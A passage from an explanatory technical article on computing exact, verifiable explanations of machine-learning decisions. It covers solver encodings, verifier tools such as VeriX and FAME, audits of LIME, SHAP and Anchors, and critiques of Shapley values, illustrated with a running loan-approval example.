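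W[1]-hardness does not determine the exact exponent. It is consistent with an algorithm for k trees whose exponent grows only like √k, which for 100 trees would be about 10 instead of 100. The Exponential Time Hypothesis rules out such an improvement for clique, but no known result rules it out for k trees.

Computational Complexity predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the search method that practical SAT solvers use. The algorithm also does not help with subset sum, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Queries about the pair of linear models that approves only a total of exactly 14 are therefore as hard to answer as before.

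### Does a cheap query make a model interpretable?

The loan rule can be written as a decision tree, a linear score or a neural network without hidden layers, and applicant A's smallest change is equally easy to find in all three forms. The entry for networks reflects only the hardest networks, and Barceló and colleagues list this focus on the worst case as one limitation of their measure. They suggest looking for parameters that better predict the difficulty in practice, which is roughly what Ordyniak and colleagues and Bassan and colleagues later did.

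The measure also relates the computation a query needs to the size of the model, and the same rule can be far larger in one form than in another. The bank's rule from earlier, which gives one point for each of 20 features and approves anyone with at least 11, needs only 20 weights as a linear score. A decision tree for the same rule needs 352,716 leaves, because a path can end only once 11 features have tested present or 10 missing. With 100 features and a threshold of 51, the tree would need about 2·10²⁹ leaves. The smallest change would still be computable in time polynomial in the size of the tree, but no computer could store the tree. A decision diagram, whose branches can rejoin, needs only 110 test nodes for the 20-feature rule.

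As Barceló and colleagues point out, their definition does not take people into account. It measures how long a computer needs to produce an answer, even if a reader cannot use that answer. With the parity model's small decision diagram, a program can find the smallest change or count completions almost instantly, yet every sufficient reason lists all 784 pixels of an image. Conversely, a loan officer can read and apply a page-long decision set that a program would take far too long to analyse.

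## How are exact answers computed, and how large a model can they reach?

A query that is hard in the worst case may still be answerable for a given model, and programs usually try to answer it with a general-purpose solver. To check whether some features are a sufficient reason for a decision, a program encodes as constraints how the model computes its output, the fixed values of those features, and the requirement that the decision be different. The solver then searches for an input that satisfies all of these constraints. Any such input is a counterexample, and the features are a sufficient reason if the solver proves that none exists.

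Scores under the loan rule are whole numbers, so the bank rejects an applicant whose score is at most 4. To check income and contract for applicant A, the solver receives

x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 and x4 each 0 or 1,
3·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 + x4 ≤ 4.

Income and contract already give 5 points, so the constraints contradict each other and {1,2} is sufficient. If we fix income and the clean record instead, the solver finds the exception (1,0,1,0), which scores 4.

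A SAT solver needs the same statement as clauses. "The bank rejects" becomes

(NOT x1 OR NOT x2) AND (NOT x1 OR NOT x3 OR NOT x4),

and the first clause is false once x1 and x2 are both 1. For the smallest change, an optimisation solver minimises the number of altered features, subject to a score of at most 4. Its answer for A is one change, the loss of income, along with a proof that no smaller change exists.

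The deletion procedure runs the sufficiency check once per feature. Its result depends on whether the solver or verifier is *sound*, meaning it reports "no exception" only when there is none, and *complete*, meaning it can always prove that there is no exception when that is true. If the verifier is sound but incomplete, the procedure still returns a sufficient reason, because it keeps every feature that it can't prove removable, but that reason may contain unnecessary features. Most of the recent progress on large networks comes from accepting these possible extra features.

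### Encoding trees and networks

In a random forest, each tree votes for a class. The clauses encode which leaf an input reaches in each tree, how that tree votes, and the total votes for each class. The solver then searches for an input that has the same values for the fixed features but that a majority of trees assign to another class.

Boosted trees add up numbers instead of votes, which suits *MaxSAT*. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy every hard clause and maximises the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. We can write the loan rule as four trees that each test one feature and contribute 3, 2, 1 and 1 points. The hard clauses fix A's income and contract. Each feature also has a soft clause, weighted by its points, that is satisfied if the feature is missing. The solver can satisfy only the soft clauses for the record and the savings, whose weights total 2. A's score can therefore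 fall from 7 to no lower than 5, so {1,2} is sufficient.

ReLU networks need *mixed-integer programming*, which handles linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. In their 2018 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues describe each unit y = relu(w·x + b) with an extra number s and a switch z:

w·x + b = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0,
if z = 1 then y = 0, and if z = 0 then s = 0.

For example, the vertex cover network has a unit relu(1 − a − b). If a and b are both 1, the weighted sum is −1, so z = 1, y = 0 and s = 1. If both are 0, the sum is 1, so z = 0, y = 1 and s = 0.

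Once every switch is set, only linear constraints remain, which are easy to solve. But 20 units have about a million combinations of switches, and each further unit doubles the number. A solver avoids most of them by computing the range of each unit's weighted sum. If no allowed input makes the sum negative, the switch must be 0.

Interval arithmetic gives such ranges with little computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy network in which one unit computes 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3. If x2 and x3 are fixed at 1 and x1 can be anything from 0 to 1, the unit's value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying the ranges forward to the output gives 46 to 55 for the predicted class and 15 to 22 for the other. These ranges don't overlap, so x2 and x3 are sufficient and no solver is needed.

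Overlapping ranges are inconclusive, however, because interval arithmetic ignores how units depend on each other. If two units both output x1 and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the calculated range is −1 to 1. In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) therefore try the intervals first. If the intervals don't settle the check, the program uses them to tighten the constraints and remove switches before it calls the solver. In their experiments, this cut explanation time by up to 89%, with the largest reductions on larger networks.

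The same constraints can also make an explanation apply to more people. Instead of "height 180 cm and age 56", a solver can look for ranges such as "height 175 to 185 cm and age 50 to 60" that still guarantee the prediction. Widening one range may leave less room for the others, so Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, limit how far some ranges can grow at first. Their explanations covered up to 73% more instances than a method without this limit, but took 56% longer to compute.

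### From one pixel at a time to batches

Ignatiev and colleagues' program, which used one solver call per feature, explained networks with a single hidden layer of at most 20 units. On small tables of data, it found a subset-minimal reason in less than a second on average. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits, a reason took an average of 53 seconds and contained 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500. The program found no minimum reason for any image within an hour.

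The procedure tried to remove pixels in order from the top left to the bottom right. The pixels it kept as reasons for a 1 and a 3 were therefore at the bottom of the image, and they had to rule out the only other digit the network could choose. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are logically correct but give a reader little idea of why the network chose the digit. Removing pixels far from the centre first, or dark pixels first, gave different explanations of the same decisions.

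*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) changes one pixel at a time, measures how much the network's confidence falls, and tries to drop the least sensitive pixels first. It uses the neural network verifier Marabou and considers only inputs within an ε-ball around the original image. For digits with ε = 0.05, its reasons averaged 181 of 784 pixels and took 175 seconds, compared with 294 pixels and 157 seconds for a random order. For traffic signs with 1,024 pixels and ε = 0.005, they averaged 357 pixels and took 854 seconds, compared with 384 pixels and 814 seconds for a random order. Ignatiev and colleagues' reasons hold for all pixel values, so they are not directly comparable with these.

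The program also produces counterfactuals without extra computation. It keeps a pixel in the explanation when the verifier finds an image with a different classification that would be possible if that pixel could vary. Each pixel in the explanation therefore comes with an example of an image it rules out.

VeriX+, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced, improves on this in several ways:

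- **A better order.** The program lets each pixel vary by up to ε and calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It tries to drop the pixels with the highest bounds first, since they seem to do the least harm.
- **Batches.** It checks whether it can drop half of the pixels together, and splits the batch if it can't. If the first 392 pixels are all unnecessary, one call replaces 392. The result is the same as with one pixel at a time, because if a whole batch can go, so can each of its pixels in turn. If every pixel is needed, however, batches can take up to about twice as many calls.
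- **Likely exceptions first.** A network with ten classes requires up to nine comparisons per check. The program starts with the runner-up class, where an exception is most likely, and stops as soon as it finds one.

Compared with VeriX, the new order made explanations 38% smaller on the traffic signs, and the faster search took 90% less time on the digits. Wu and colleagues also adapted the QuickXplain algorithm into a different search that tends to find smaller explanations but takes longer than searching in batches.

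### Replacing the network with something simpler

Fewer calls don't help much if each call takes too long. Bassan and colleagues shorten each call by running it on a smaller network. They merge units that behave similarly on the allowed inputs and keep track of the error this introduces. For example, if two units always output between 0.98 and 1, a single unit with that range can replace both. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that always includes the original network's output.

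If a set of features is sufficient for the smaller network, it is also sufficient for the original. If it is not sufficient for the smaller network, the merging may be the cause, so the program restores some of the units and tries again to remove features. It repeats this, enlarging the network and shrinking the explanation, until it can remove no more features. A user can stop at any stage and still have a sufficient reason. Bassan and colleagues report that this produced much smaller explanations than earlier verifier-based methods, and did so more efficiently.

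*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) removes the fixed order. Features that pass separate checks cannot always be dropped together. Applicant A stays approved after losing either the contract or the savings, but is rejected after losing both.

FAME instead gives each feature a penalty and keeps the total for the features left open within a limit. A's score is two points above the threshold, so the limit is 2. Leaving income, contract, record or savings open could lower the score by 3, 2, 1 or 1 points, respectively. The record and the savings can be left open together because their penalties add up to 2, but the contract and the savings add up to 3. Neural networks don't have fixed penalties like these, but a method called CROWN can calculate a linear function that is always at least as large as a rival class's lead over the predicted class, and the coefficients of this function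 provide the penalties. Each rival class has its own limit, so finding the largest set of features to leave open is a knapsack problem with several limits. FAME solves it greedily, by repeatedly picking the feature that uses the smallest share of its tightest limit.

The linear bounds are often loose because they cover inputs where every feature varies at once. FAME therefore calculates bounds for inputs where only a few features vary, drops a batch of up to that many features, and recalculates. It compares the results for different batch sizes and repeats until it can drop no more features.

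The table shows average results for images where some change within ε alters the class. Both programs ran on the same networks, with ε = 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs.

| Network | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: pixels | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
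| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster in every case, and its explanations were smaller in three of the four, although the paper describes the gains in size as consistent. FAME's explanations need not be minimal, but they can be smaller than VeriX+'s because a subset-minimal reason can be far from the smallest one, and FAME reaches a different part of the search space. Running VeriX+ on FAME's output makes the result subset-minimal. For the convolutional sign network, this extra step removed nothing from the explanation and raised the total time from 7 to 138 seconds.

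FAME also explained decisions of ResNet-2B, a network with two residual blocks, in which some connections skip layers. The network classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels from the CIFAR-10 data set. The exact VeriX+ pipeline consistently ran out of time or memory on it. With ε = 2/255, FAME dropped only five or six pixels on average after its first round of bounds. Repeated refinement raised this to 476, in about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. However, Boumazouza and colleagues also report an average of 241 dropped pixels for the full pipeline, and do not explain the difference. The explanations therefore contained an average of either 548 or 783 pixels, more than half of the image in both cases. FAME does not guarantee that all of these pixels are necessary.

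### Designing a network that is easier to explain

In a *neural additive model*, each feature's points come from its own small network. As in any additive model, ranking the features gives a minimum sufficient reason. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) first narrows down the range of each small network, a step that can run in parallel for all of them. Finding a minimum reason then takes a logarithmic number of verifier calls, on the order of ten for 1,000 features. Counting the preparation, the total number of calls is linear.

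The drawback is that such a model cannot represent interactions. It can't learn, for instance, that savings matter only to applicants without a permanent contract. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study models that also include components for small groups of features:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + ...

They prove that finding a minimum sufficient reason is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if the number of features per component is capped at some constant. This is plausible because a component with three features can represent a clause of a logical formula, and the sum of the components can represent the whole formula. The theorem does not establish that the problem is hard when each component uses at most two features.

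Under standard assumptions, Σ₂ᵖ-hardness rules out an exact method that needs only polynomially many verifier calls in the worst case. Refaeli and colleagues conclude that the number must be exponential, but this does not follow, because some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

One way around the hardness result is to ask for a stronger guarantee that is easier to check. Suppose a model has the components f₁₂ and f₂₃, and we fix x₁ and x₃ at 1 but leave x₂ free.

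| x2 | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is positive in both cases, so x1 and x3 are a sufficient reason for a positive decision. Refaeli and colleagues call a set *strongly sufficient* if the decision holds even when x2 can take a different value in each component. Here, setting x2 to 0 in f₁₂ and to 1 in f₂₃ gives −4, so x1 and x3 are not strongly sufficient. Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient, but the smallest strongly sufficient set may contain more features than sufficiency requires.

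A program can analyse each component separately. For every subset of a component's features, it computes lower and upper bounds on the points the component could lose if those features were left open. A solver then chooses the smallest set twice, once using the upper bounds and once using the lower bounds. The upper bounds give a set that is guaranteed to be strongly sufficient, and the lower bounds give a minimum size for any such set. If the set has that minimum size, it is the smallest possible. Otherwise the program tightens the bounds and repeats, for at most linearly many rounds.

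The other way is to use a model with few interactions. If income interacts with the contract and the contract interacts with savings, the program merges all three into one group. Groups don't share features, so strong and ordinary sufficiency coincide, and the same algorithm finds a true minimum reason. The groups have to stay small, because a group of six features already has 63 non-empty subsets.

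Refaeli and colleagues tested such sparse models, with interactions between pairs of features, on nine data sets with ε = 0.1. They compared their algorithm with the deletion procedure, using the same verifier for both. Sizes in the table are average percentages of all features.

| Data set | Minimum: size | Deletion: size | Minimum: seconds | Deletion: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 19.5% | 25.7% | 867 | 1,070 |
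| Bike Sharing | 23.5% | 29.1% | 243 | 582 |
| Breast Cancer | 1.6% | 2.4% | 46 | 172 |
| California Housing | 15.7% | 16.9% | 50 | 10 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 19.7% | 31.5% | 40 | 1,334 |
| Diabetes | 8.8% | 11.6% | 69 | 79 |
| German Credit | 31.3% | 66.3% | 216 | 3,064 |
| Heart Disease | 18.9% | 24.5% | 183 | 921 |
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 21.1% | 55.2% | 710 | 2,991 |

Minimum reasons can't be larger than subset-minimal ones, but on the two credit data sets they were less than half the size. So the gap between the two can be much larger than in the early experiments on small networks, where it was at most two features on average. Deletion was faster on California Housing, and also on Diabetes if it tried the least sensitive features first. The breast cancer figure of 1.6% is less than one feature per patient on average, so for many patients the empty set was sufficient.

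For models with interactions between all pairs of features, Refaeli and colleagues used strong sufficiency. Their algorithm was the fastest on eight of the nine data sets but found the smallest explanations on only four. On HELOC, its explanations averaged 38% of the features and took 910 seconds, compared with 72% and 3,596 seconds for deletion. Choosing the sparse version of the model instead of the one with all pairs lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Larger interactions are harder to handle. On Bike Sharing, raising the limit from two features per interaction to four increased accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the algorithm no longer finished for every input.

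### The largest models so far

The largest network in any of these experiments, by number of ReLU units, is a traffic sign classifier from the original VeriX paper, with 106,416 units. Wu and colleagues took an average of 8,770 seconds, almost two and a half hours, to explain each decision with ε = 0.03. FAME's ResNet has only about 6,000 units, judging by its layer sizes, so FAME's advance is in the type of architecture rather than size.

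Both results rely on incomplete verification, so they guarantee that the features are sufficient but not that all of them are needed. On the small digit network, VeriX's explanations grew from 181 to 331 pixels when an incomplete method replaced the exact verifier. The networks used with the exact verifier in the VeriX and FAME experiments had at most 60 ReLU units. VeriX took 12,935 seconds per traffic sign with ε = 0.03 on a convolutional network with only 20 ReLU units. The incomplete method took less time on the network with 106,416 ReLU units, though it ran on different hardware.

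Wu and colleagues describe a 2021 method by La Malfa and colleagues for explaining models that classify the sentiment of a text. It finds words that guarantee the same classification even if each of the other words is replaced by one of its closest neighbours. Each word then has only a short list of alternatives, whereas a pixel can take infinitely many values.

None of these systems can explain a decision of a whole large language model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies solvers to transformers, the architecture behind such models, but only to small circuits within them. A solver can check, for example, whether a circuit makes the same decision as a short reference program on every input in a stated domain, or whether each connection in the circuit is necessary. The paper explicitly does not attempt to verify arbitrary language models end to end. Extracting checkable circuits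 from trained models proved difficult, so the paper turns to building circuits that a solver can check from the start.

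## How often do heuristic explanations give a wrong answer?

Solvers can explain only fairly small models exactly, so most people use heuristic methods such as LIME, SHAP and Anchors, which mainly require running the model on chosen inputs. Refaeli and colleagues note that these methods typically rely on sampling, local approximations or assumptions about how inputs vary, and so provide no guarantees. An exact tool can check the heuristic methods' answers on a small model.

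### How the three methods work

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates the model near one instance with a linear score. It randomly alters the instance many times, runs the model on each altered version, and fits a linear score to the outputs, giving closer versions more weight. The features with the largest weights form the explanation. Suppose LIME explains applicant B's approval and, for simplicity, gives all 16 possible inputs equal weight. The best-fitting score is

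−5/16 + 5/8·x1 + 3/8·x2 + 1/8·x3 + 1/8·x4.

Income and the contract have the largest weights. LIME doesn't check whether the top features guarantee the decision, though a reader could easily mistake them for a sufficient reason. Koriche and colleagues point out that LIME's score can differ from the model's output even on the instance being explained. For B, the score above gives 9/16, while the model's output is 1. Many variants of LIME change the sampling. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes one that concentrates on samples near the decision boundary and another that estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs.

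SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates each feature's Shapley value, which is the average change in v(S) when the feature is added to the set S of features already revealed, taken over all orders of revealing the features. Here v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the instance's values and the others vary. Since n features form 2ⁿ sets, SHAP usually estimates this average from a sample of them. The calculation is closer to counting completions than to checking whether a feature is relevant, meaning that it appears in at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason. If the open features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, v(S) is the share of completions with output 1.

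Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, returns a rule such as "if the applicant has an income, the bank approves". A rule's *precision* is the share of matching inputs that get the same output as the instance being explained. Anchors adds conditions one at a time and estimates the precision by sampling, until the precision exceeds a threshold such as 0.95 with high confidence. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, looks for the shortest such rule, while *MAnchors* (2025) defines the goal as the rule that covers the most inputs. In both cases, the rule is meant to be a δ-sufficient reason, which allows a small share of exceptions. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) also treats the output of Anchors as a statement about probabilistic sufficiency.

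### The 2019 audit

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) reported the first audit of this kind in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They trained boosted trees on five public data sets, with 50 trees of depth 3 for each class, and explained every distinct input with LIME and Anchors. They then used a solver to check whether each explanation was a sufficient reason.

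LIME requires the number of features to return as an input, so Ignatiev and colleagues set it to the size of a subset-minimal reason already computed for the same input. That size is three for applicant B, so the linear score above would select income, the contract and either the record or the savings. This selection fails the check because an applicant with an income and a clean record but no contract and no savings scores only 4.

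The table shows the share of explanations that were *not* sufficient. Marques-Silva later published the same table with figures for SHAP.

| Data set (features) | Inputs | LIME | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (12) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 70.7% | 80.5% |
| Lending (9) | 4,414 | 24.0% | 17.0% | 3.0% |
| Recidivism (15) | 3,696 | 94.1% | 85.9% | 99.4% |
| COMPAS (11) | 778 | 71.9% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
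| German credit (21) | 1,000 | 85.3% | 63.0% | 99.7% |

Over all 15,467 inputs, 61% of LIME's explanations failed, as did 58% of SHAP's and 64% of Anchors'. Some of the explanations that passed contained superfluous features, and on the German credit data every SHAP explanation that passed did.

Anchors failed so often partly because its rules were too short. On the German credit data, they averaged 2.2 conditions, while the smallest sufficient reasons averaged 6.3. On the lending data, where Anchors did well, its rules averaged 1.3 conditions and the smallest sufficient reasons 1.4.

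Ignatiev and colleagues give an example of a wrong heuristic explanation, using a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model has one tree per class, each with a single test, and predicts the class with the highest score. For a pit viper, Anchors returned "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, therefore reptile". A toad in the training data also meets these conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The toad has no tail, so its "amphibian" score is 0.008, and it isn't venomous, so its "reptile" score is −0.044.

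The same solver can repair such an explanation. It starts from the whole instance and runs the deletion procedure, but first tries to drop the features the heuristic left out. For the pit viper, this gives "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail", which keeps two of the original four conditions. On four of the five data sets, a repair took less than half a second on average, about as long as running LIME. On the German credit data, it took 8 seconds.

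### How common are the exceptions?

The solver stops at the first exception, so its check doesn't show how common exceptions are. A second audit from 2019, *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* by Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, measured how often the rules from Anchors held. It used binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are either −1 or 1, so that a logical formula could represent the whole network. A *model counter*, a program that counts a formula's solutions, then estimated the precision of each rule.

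For 300 random inputs per data set, Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99. The table shows the average difference between the reported precision and the precision the counter computed. "Nearby" inputs match the rule and differ from the instance in at most half of the other features.

| Data set | Network's accuracy | Gap, all inputs | Gap, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
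| Lending | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

On the census data, rules with a reported precision of 0.99 therefore held for only about 65% of matching inputs on average. The counts are also approximate. At the chosen settings, the counter guarantees a result within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with 80% confidence, although Narodytska and colleagues cite a typical error of about 4%. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) later introduced a counter that handles binarized networks directly and produces certificates that a separate program can check.

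Anchors may have estimated its own quantity accurately despite these gaps. The counter treats every combination of feature values as equally likely, whereas Anchors, for tabular data, fills in the open features with values from the training data. For example, if 90% of applicants have each loan feature, independently of the others, Anchors could correctly report a precision of 0.98 for applicant A's income alone. The counter would compute 5/8, a gap of about 0.36, and a solver would reject the explanation.

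### Repetitions since 2025

Newer checks on neural networks also found that most explanations were not sufficient. Bassan and colleagues, who explain networks by merging similar units, used a verifier to check explanations from Anchors and SIS, another heuristic that selects features, and found that at most 25% were sufficient. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) reports that, on every data set it used, fewer than 20% of Anchors' explanations were sufficient.

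*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reran the original Anchors experiments on census, recidivism and lending data, with boosted trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks. It looked for pairs of rules that predict different classes but can apply to the same input. Conflicts appeared in all twelve combinations of data and model, least often for random forests and most often for logistic regression. Two sufficient reasons can never conflict, because the model gives only one output for the shared input. At least one rule in each conflicting pair must therefore have exceptions, and no solver is needed to show this.

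Comparisons of rankings are weaker evidence. *Extending XReason* (2025) ranked features with SHAP, LIME and a formal method on data about network attacks. It measured agreement with the formal ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.11 for SHAP and 0.15 for LIME. But SHAP and LIME aren't designed to reproduce the formal method's ranking, so disagreement alone doesn't make theirs wrong.

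### Did the heuristics promise this much?

A sufficient reason must hold for every completion, and none of the three heuristics guarantees this. LIME describes the model near the instance, SHAP reports averages, and Anchors allows exceptions. Ignatiev and colleagues themselves say it is unsurprising that most local explanations fail over the whole input space.

The 2019 solver check also counted combinations of features that never occur in reality. Some explanations may have failed only because of those combinations, so the failure rates in the first table are upper limits on the rates for realistic inputs. At least one exception, the toad, is real, but the audit doesn't report how many others are.

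Both 2019 audits used small models of tabular data with at most 21 features. Ignatiev and colleagues expected their method to work only for small and medium-sized models. The failure rates may be higher or lower for the large networks that people most often explain with heuristics, where exact checks are infeasible.

### Can an irrelevant feature deserve a score?

A different objection to SHAP applies even when the Shapley values are exact. Applicant B has no permanent contract, but whether B has one is irrelevant to the approval. To calculate the contract's Shapley value, we take each set of other facts the bank might already know about B and measure how much learning "no contract" changes the share of completions approved. We then add up these changes, weighting each by the fraction of the 24 possible orders in which exactly that set of facts comes before the contract.

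| Already known | Share approved | After "no contract" | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5/16 | 1/8 | −3/16 | 1/4 |
| income | 5/8 | 1/4 | −3/8 | 1/12 |
| record | 3/8 | 1/4 | −1/8 | 1/12 |
| savings | 3/8 | 1/4 | −1/8 | 1/12 |
| income, record | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| income, savings | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| record, savings | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/12 |
| income, record, savings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

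Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives −9/64. The same calculation gives 23/64 for income and 15/64 each for the record and the savings. The four values add up to 11/16, which is the difference between B's output of 1 and the average output of 5/16.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that such scores mislead people about which features matter. They examined all 65,536 yes/no functions of four features. In 99.67% of them, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score for at least one instance. This does little harm if the feature still ranks last, as B's contract does. But in 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one instance. Across all the functions, this happens for about 10% of instances. In decision trees they trained on six small data sets, it happened for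 3% to 59% of instances.

In one of the worst cases for Shapley values, a model outputs 1 for the instance (0,0,0,1). The output becomes 0 only if x1 stays 0 and exactly one of the other three features changes. Fixing those three features guarantees an output of 1, and fixing any smaller set does not, so x1 is irrelevant. Yet x1 has a Shapley value of −11/64 (about −0.17), which is larger in absolute value than the roughly 0.12 of each other feature. This happens because the output is always 1 when x1 is 1, so learning that x1 is 0 lowers the average output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features from four upwards, there is a model for which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms.

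One reply is that the score measures something different. If a bank employee learns about B one fact at a time, "no contract" lowers the expected chance of approval, and a score of zero would not show this. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejects a similar defence based on the sign of the score, because an irrelevant feature plays no role in producing or changing the prediction. That is true once all of B's features are known, since B would be approved with or without a contract. But the Shapley value also averages over situations in which the employee knows less, and in most of those the contract makes a difference.

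Both calculations are therefore correct, and the score misleads only those who read it as a measure of relevance. That mistake is easy to make because people usually describe Shapley values as "feature importance". B might fairly conclude from −9/64 that the approval came despite the missing contract, but might also conclude, wrongly, that the contract could have changed the decision.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that Shapley values can be defined in other ways, such as by filling in the open features from a fixed baseline input instead of averaging. It reports that baselines seemed even more problematic in initial experiments. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues had also criticised Shapley values as a measure of feature importance, arguing that fixing their mathematical problems requires further complexity, such as causal reasoning.

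The critics have also tried to repair Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) proposes a new definition of the score that is meant to avoid these flaws, and *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) presents nuSHAP, a replacement for SHAP. A simple way to make scores reflect relevance is to set v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient reason and to 0 otherwise. Applicant B's income, record and savings then get 1/3 each, and the contract gets 0. For applicant A, income gets 7/12, the contract 1/4, and the record and savings 1/12 each.

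A score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features can take more computation than ordinary Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that any such score would reveal which features are relevant. For d-DNNF circuits, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, whereas computing Shapley values takes polynomial time.

### Bad estimates and exact bounds

A score can also be wrong because the software estimates the Shapley value badly. Huang and Marques-Silva tested this on the same six data sets, giving SHAP uniformly sampled data so that its assumptions matched those of the exact calculation. SHAP ranked all the features in the right order for only 113 of 3,200 instances, or 3.5%. This is a strict test, since ten features form 45 pairs and one wrong pair is enough to fail. But in about 70% of cases, more than four pairs were in the wrong order.

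More computation can correct a bad estimate, but it would not change the −9/64 score of B's contract. A method such as LIME can also do its own task well without answering the reader's question. Koriche and colleagues compared LIME's linear scores with those of an exact solver that, unlike LIME, had to match the model's output on the instance. On the census data, LIME's average squared error was 0.144 and the solver's was 0.152. LIME fitted the neighbourhood slightly better, but without a guarantee that its score matches the model's output for the applicant.

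Computing exact Shapley values for a neural network used to require going through every set of features. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) divide the sets into groups instead. For each group, they use neural network verification to bound how much a feature can change the output. Adding up these bounds, with the appropriate weights, gives a lower and an upper bound on the feature's Shapley value. The program then splits the groups further until the two bounds are close enough.

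We can apply this idea to B's contract by grouping the eight rows of the table above according to whether they include income and the record.

| Group | Lowest change | Highest change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −3/16 | −1/8 | 1/3 |
| record, no income | −1/8 | 0 | 1/6 |
| income, no record | −3/8 | −1/4 | 1/6 |
| both | −1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted sums are −11/48 and −1/12, so the Shapley value lies between −0.23 and −0.08. Four groups are enough to prove it is negative. With a real network the limits are looser, but a group can contain billions of sets. If the network is linear within a group, the limits are exact and the program never has to split that group.

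Boetius and colleagues compared their program with an optimised full enumeration. The enumeration was faster for up to about a million sets, or 20 features, but ran out of memory beyond that. Their program computed exact values for up to 2²⁵ sets, taking about five minutes for the largest case. For a network that classifies images of digits, with each image divided into 64 patches, it found the exact values in 34 seconds despite there being 2⁶⁴ sets, because the output was constant across many of them.

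The exact values can also be used to test estimators on larger problems than before. A single run of KernelSHAP, a standard estimator, is much faster than the exact calculation but doesn't show how large its error is. On a mushroom data set, running KernelSHAP 100 times at the largest feasible sample size to see how much the results varied took 346 seconds, while the exact calculation took 25 seconds. A newer estimator, LeverageSHAP, was more accurate than KernelSHAP.

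For the largest tabular data set, with 60 features, the program proved bounds in 13 seconds but did not reach exact values within its ten-minute limit. The bounds determined each Shapley value to within plus or minus 10% of the network's output. That is precise enough to identify a dominant feature, but if all 60 features contributed about equally, each would account for less than 2% of the output, and the bounds could not show which ones counted for or against the prediction. On three other data sets with fewer than 60 features, the program did not reach this precision.

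## Is an exact guarantee worth what it costs?

More than half of the heuristic explanations in the 2019 audit named features that were not enough to determine the decision. Whether it is worth running a solver to prevent this depends on how people use the explanations. Suppose the bank tells applicant B, who has no permanent contract, that having an income and savings was enough for approval. B then leaves an old bill unpaid, loses the clean payment record and applies for a second loan. B's score is now 4, so the bank rejects the application. Without an explanation, B might have been more careful.

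When a lot depends on a decision, a wrong explanation can do more harm than none. The case for exactness is stronger because readers often can't recognise bad explanations themselves. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

A proof can also convince someone who distrusts the explainer. If the bank and a rejected applicant both run LIME with different random samples, they may get different features, and neither can show that the other is wrong. If they disagree about whether a reason is sufficient, a single counterexample proves that it isn't. Applicant A can confirm that income and contract are enough by adding 3 and 2. For a neural network, the proof may be very long, but a second program can check it.

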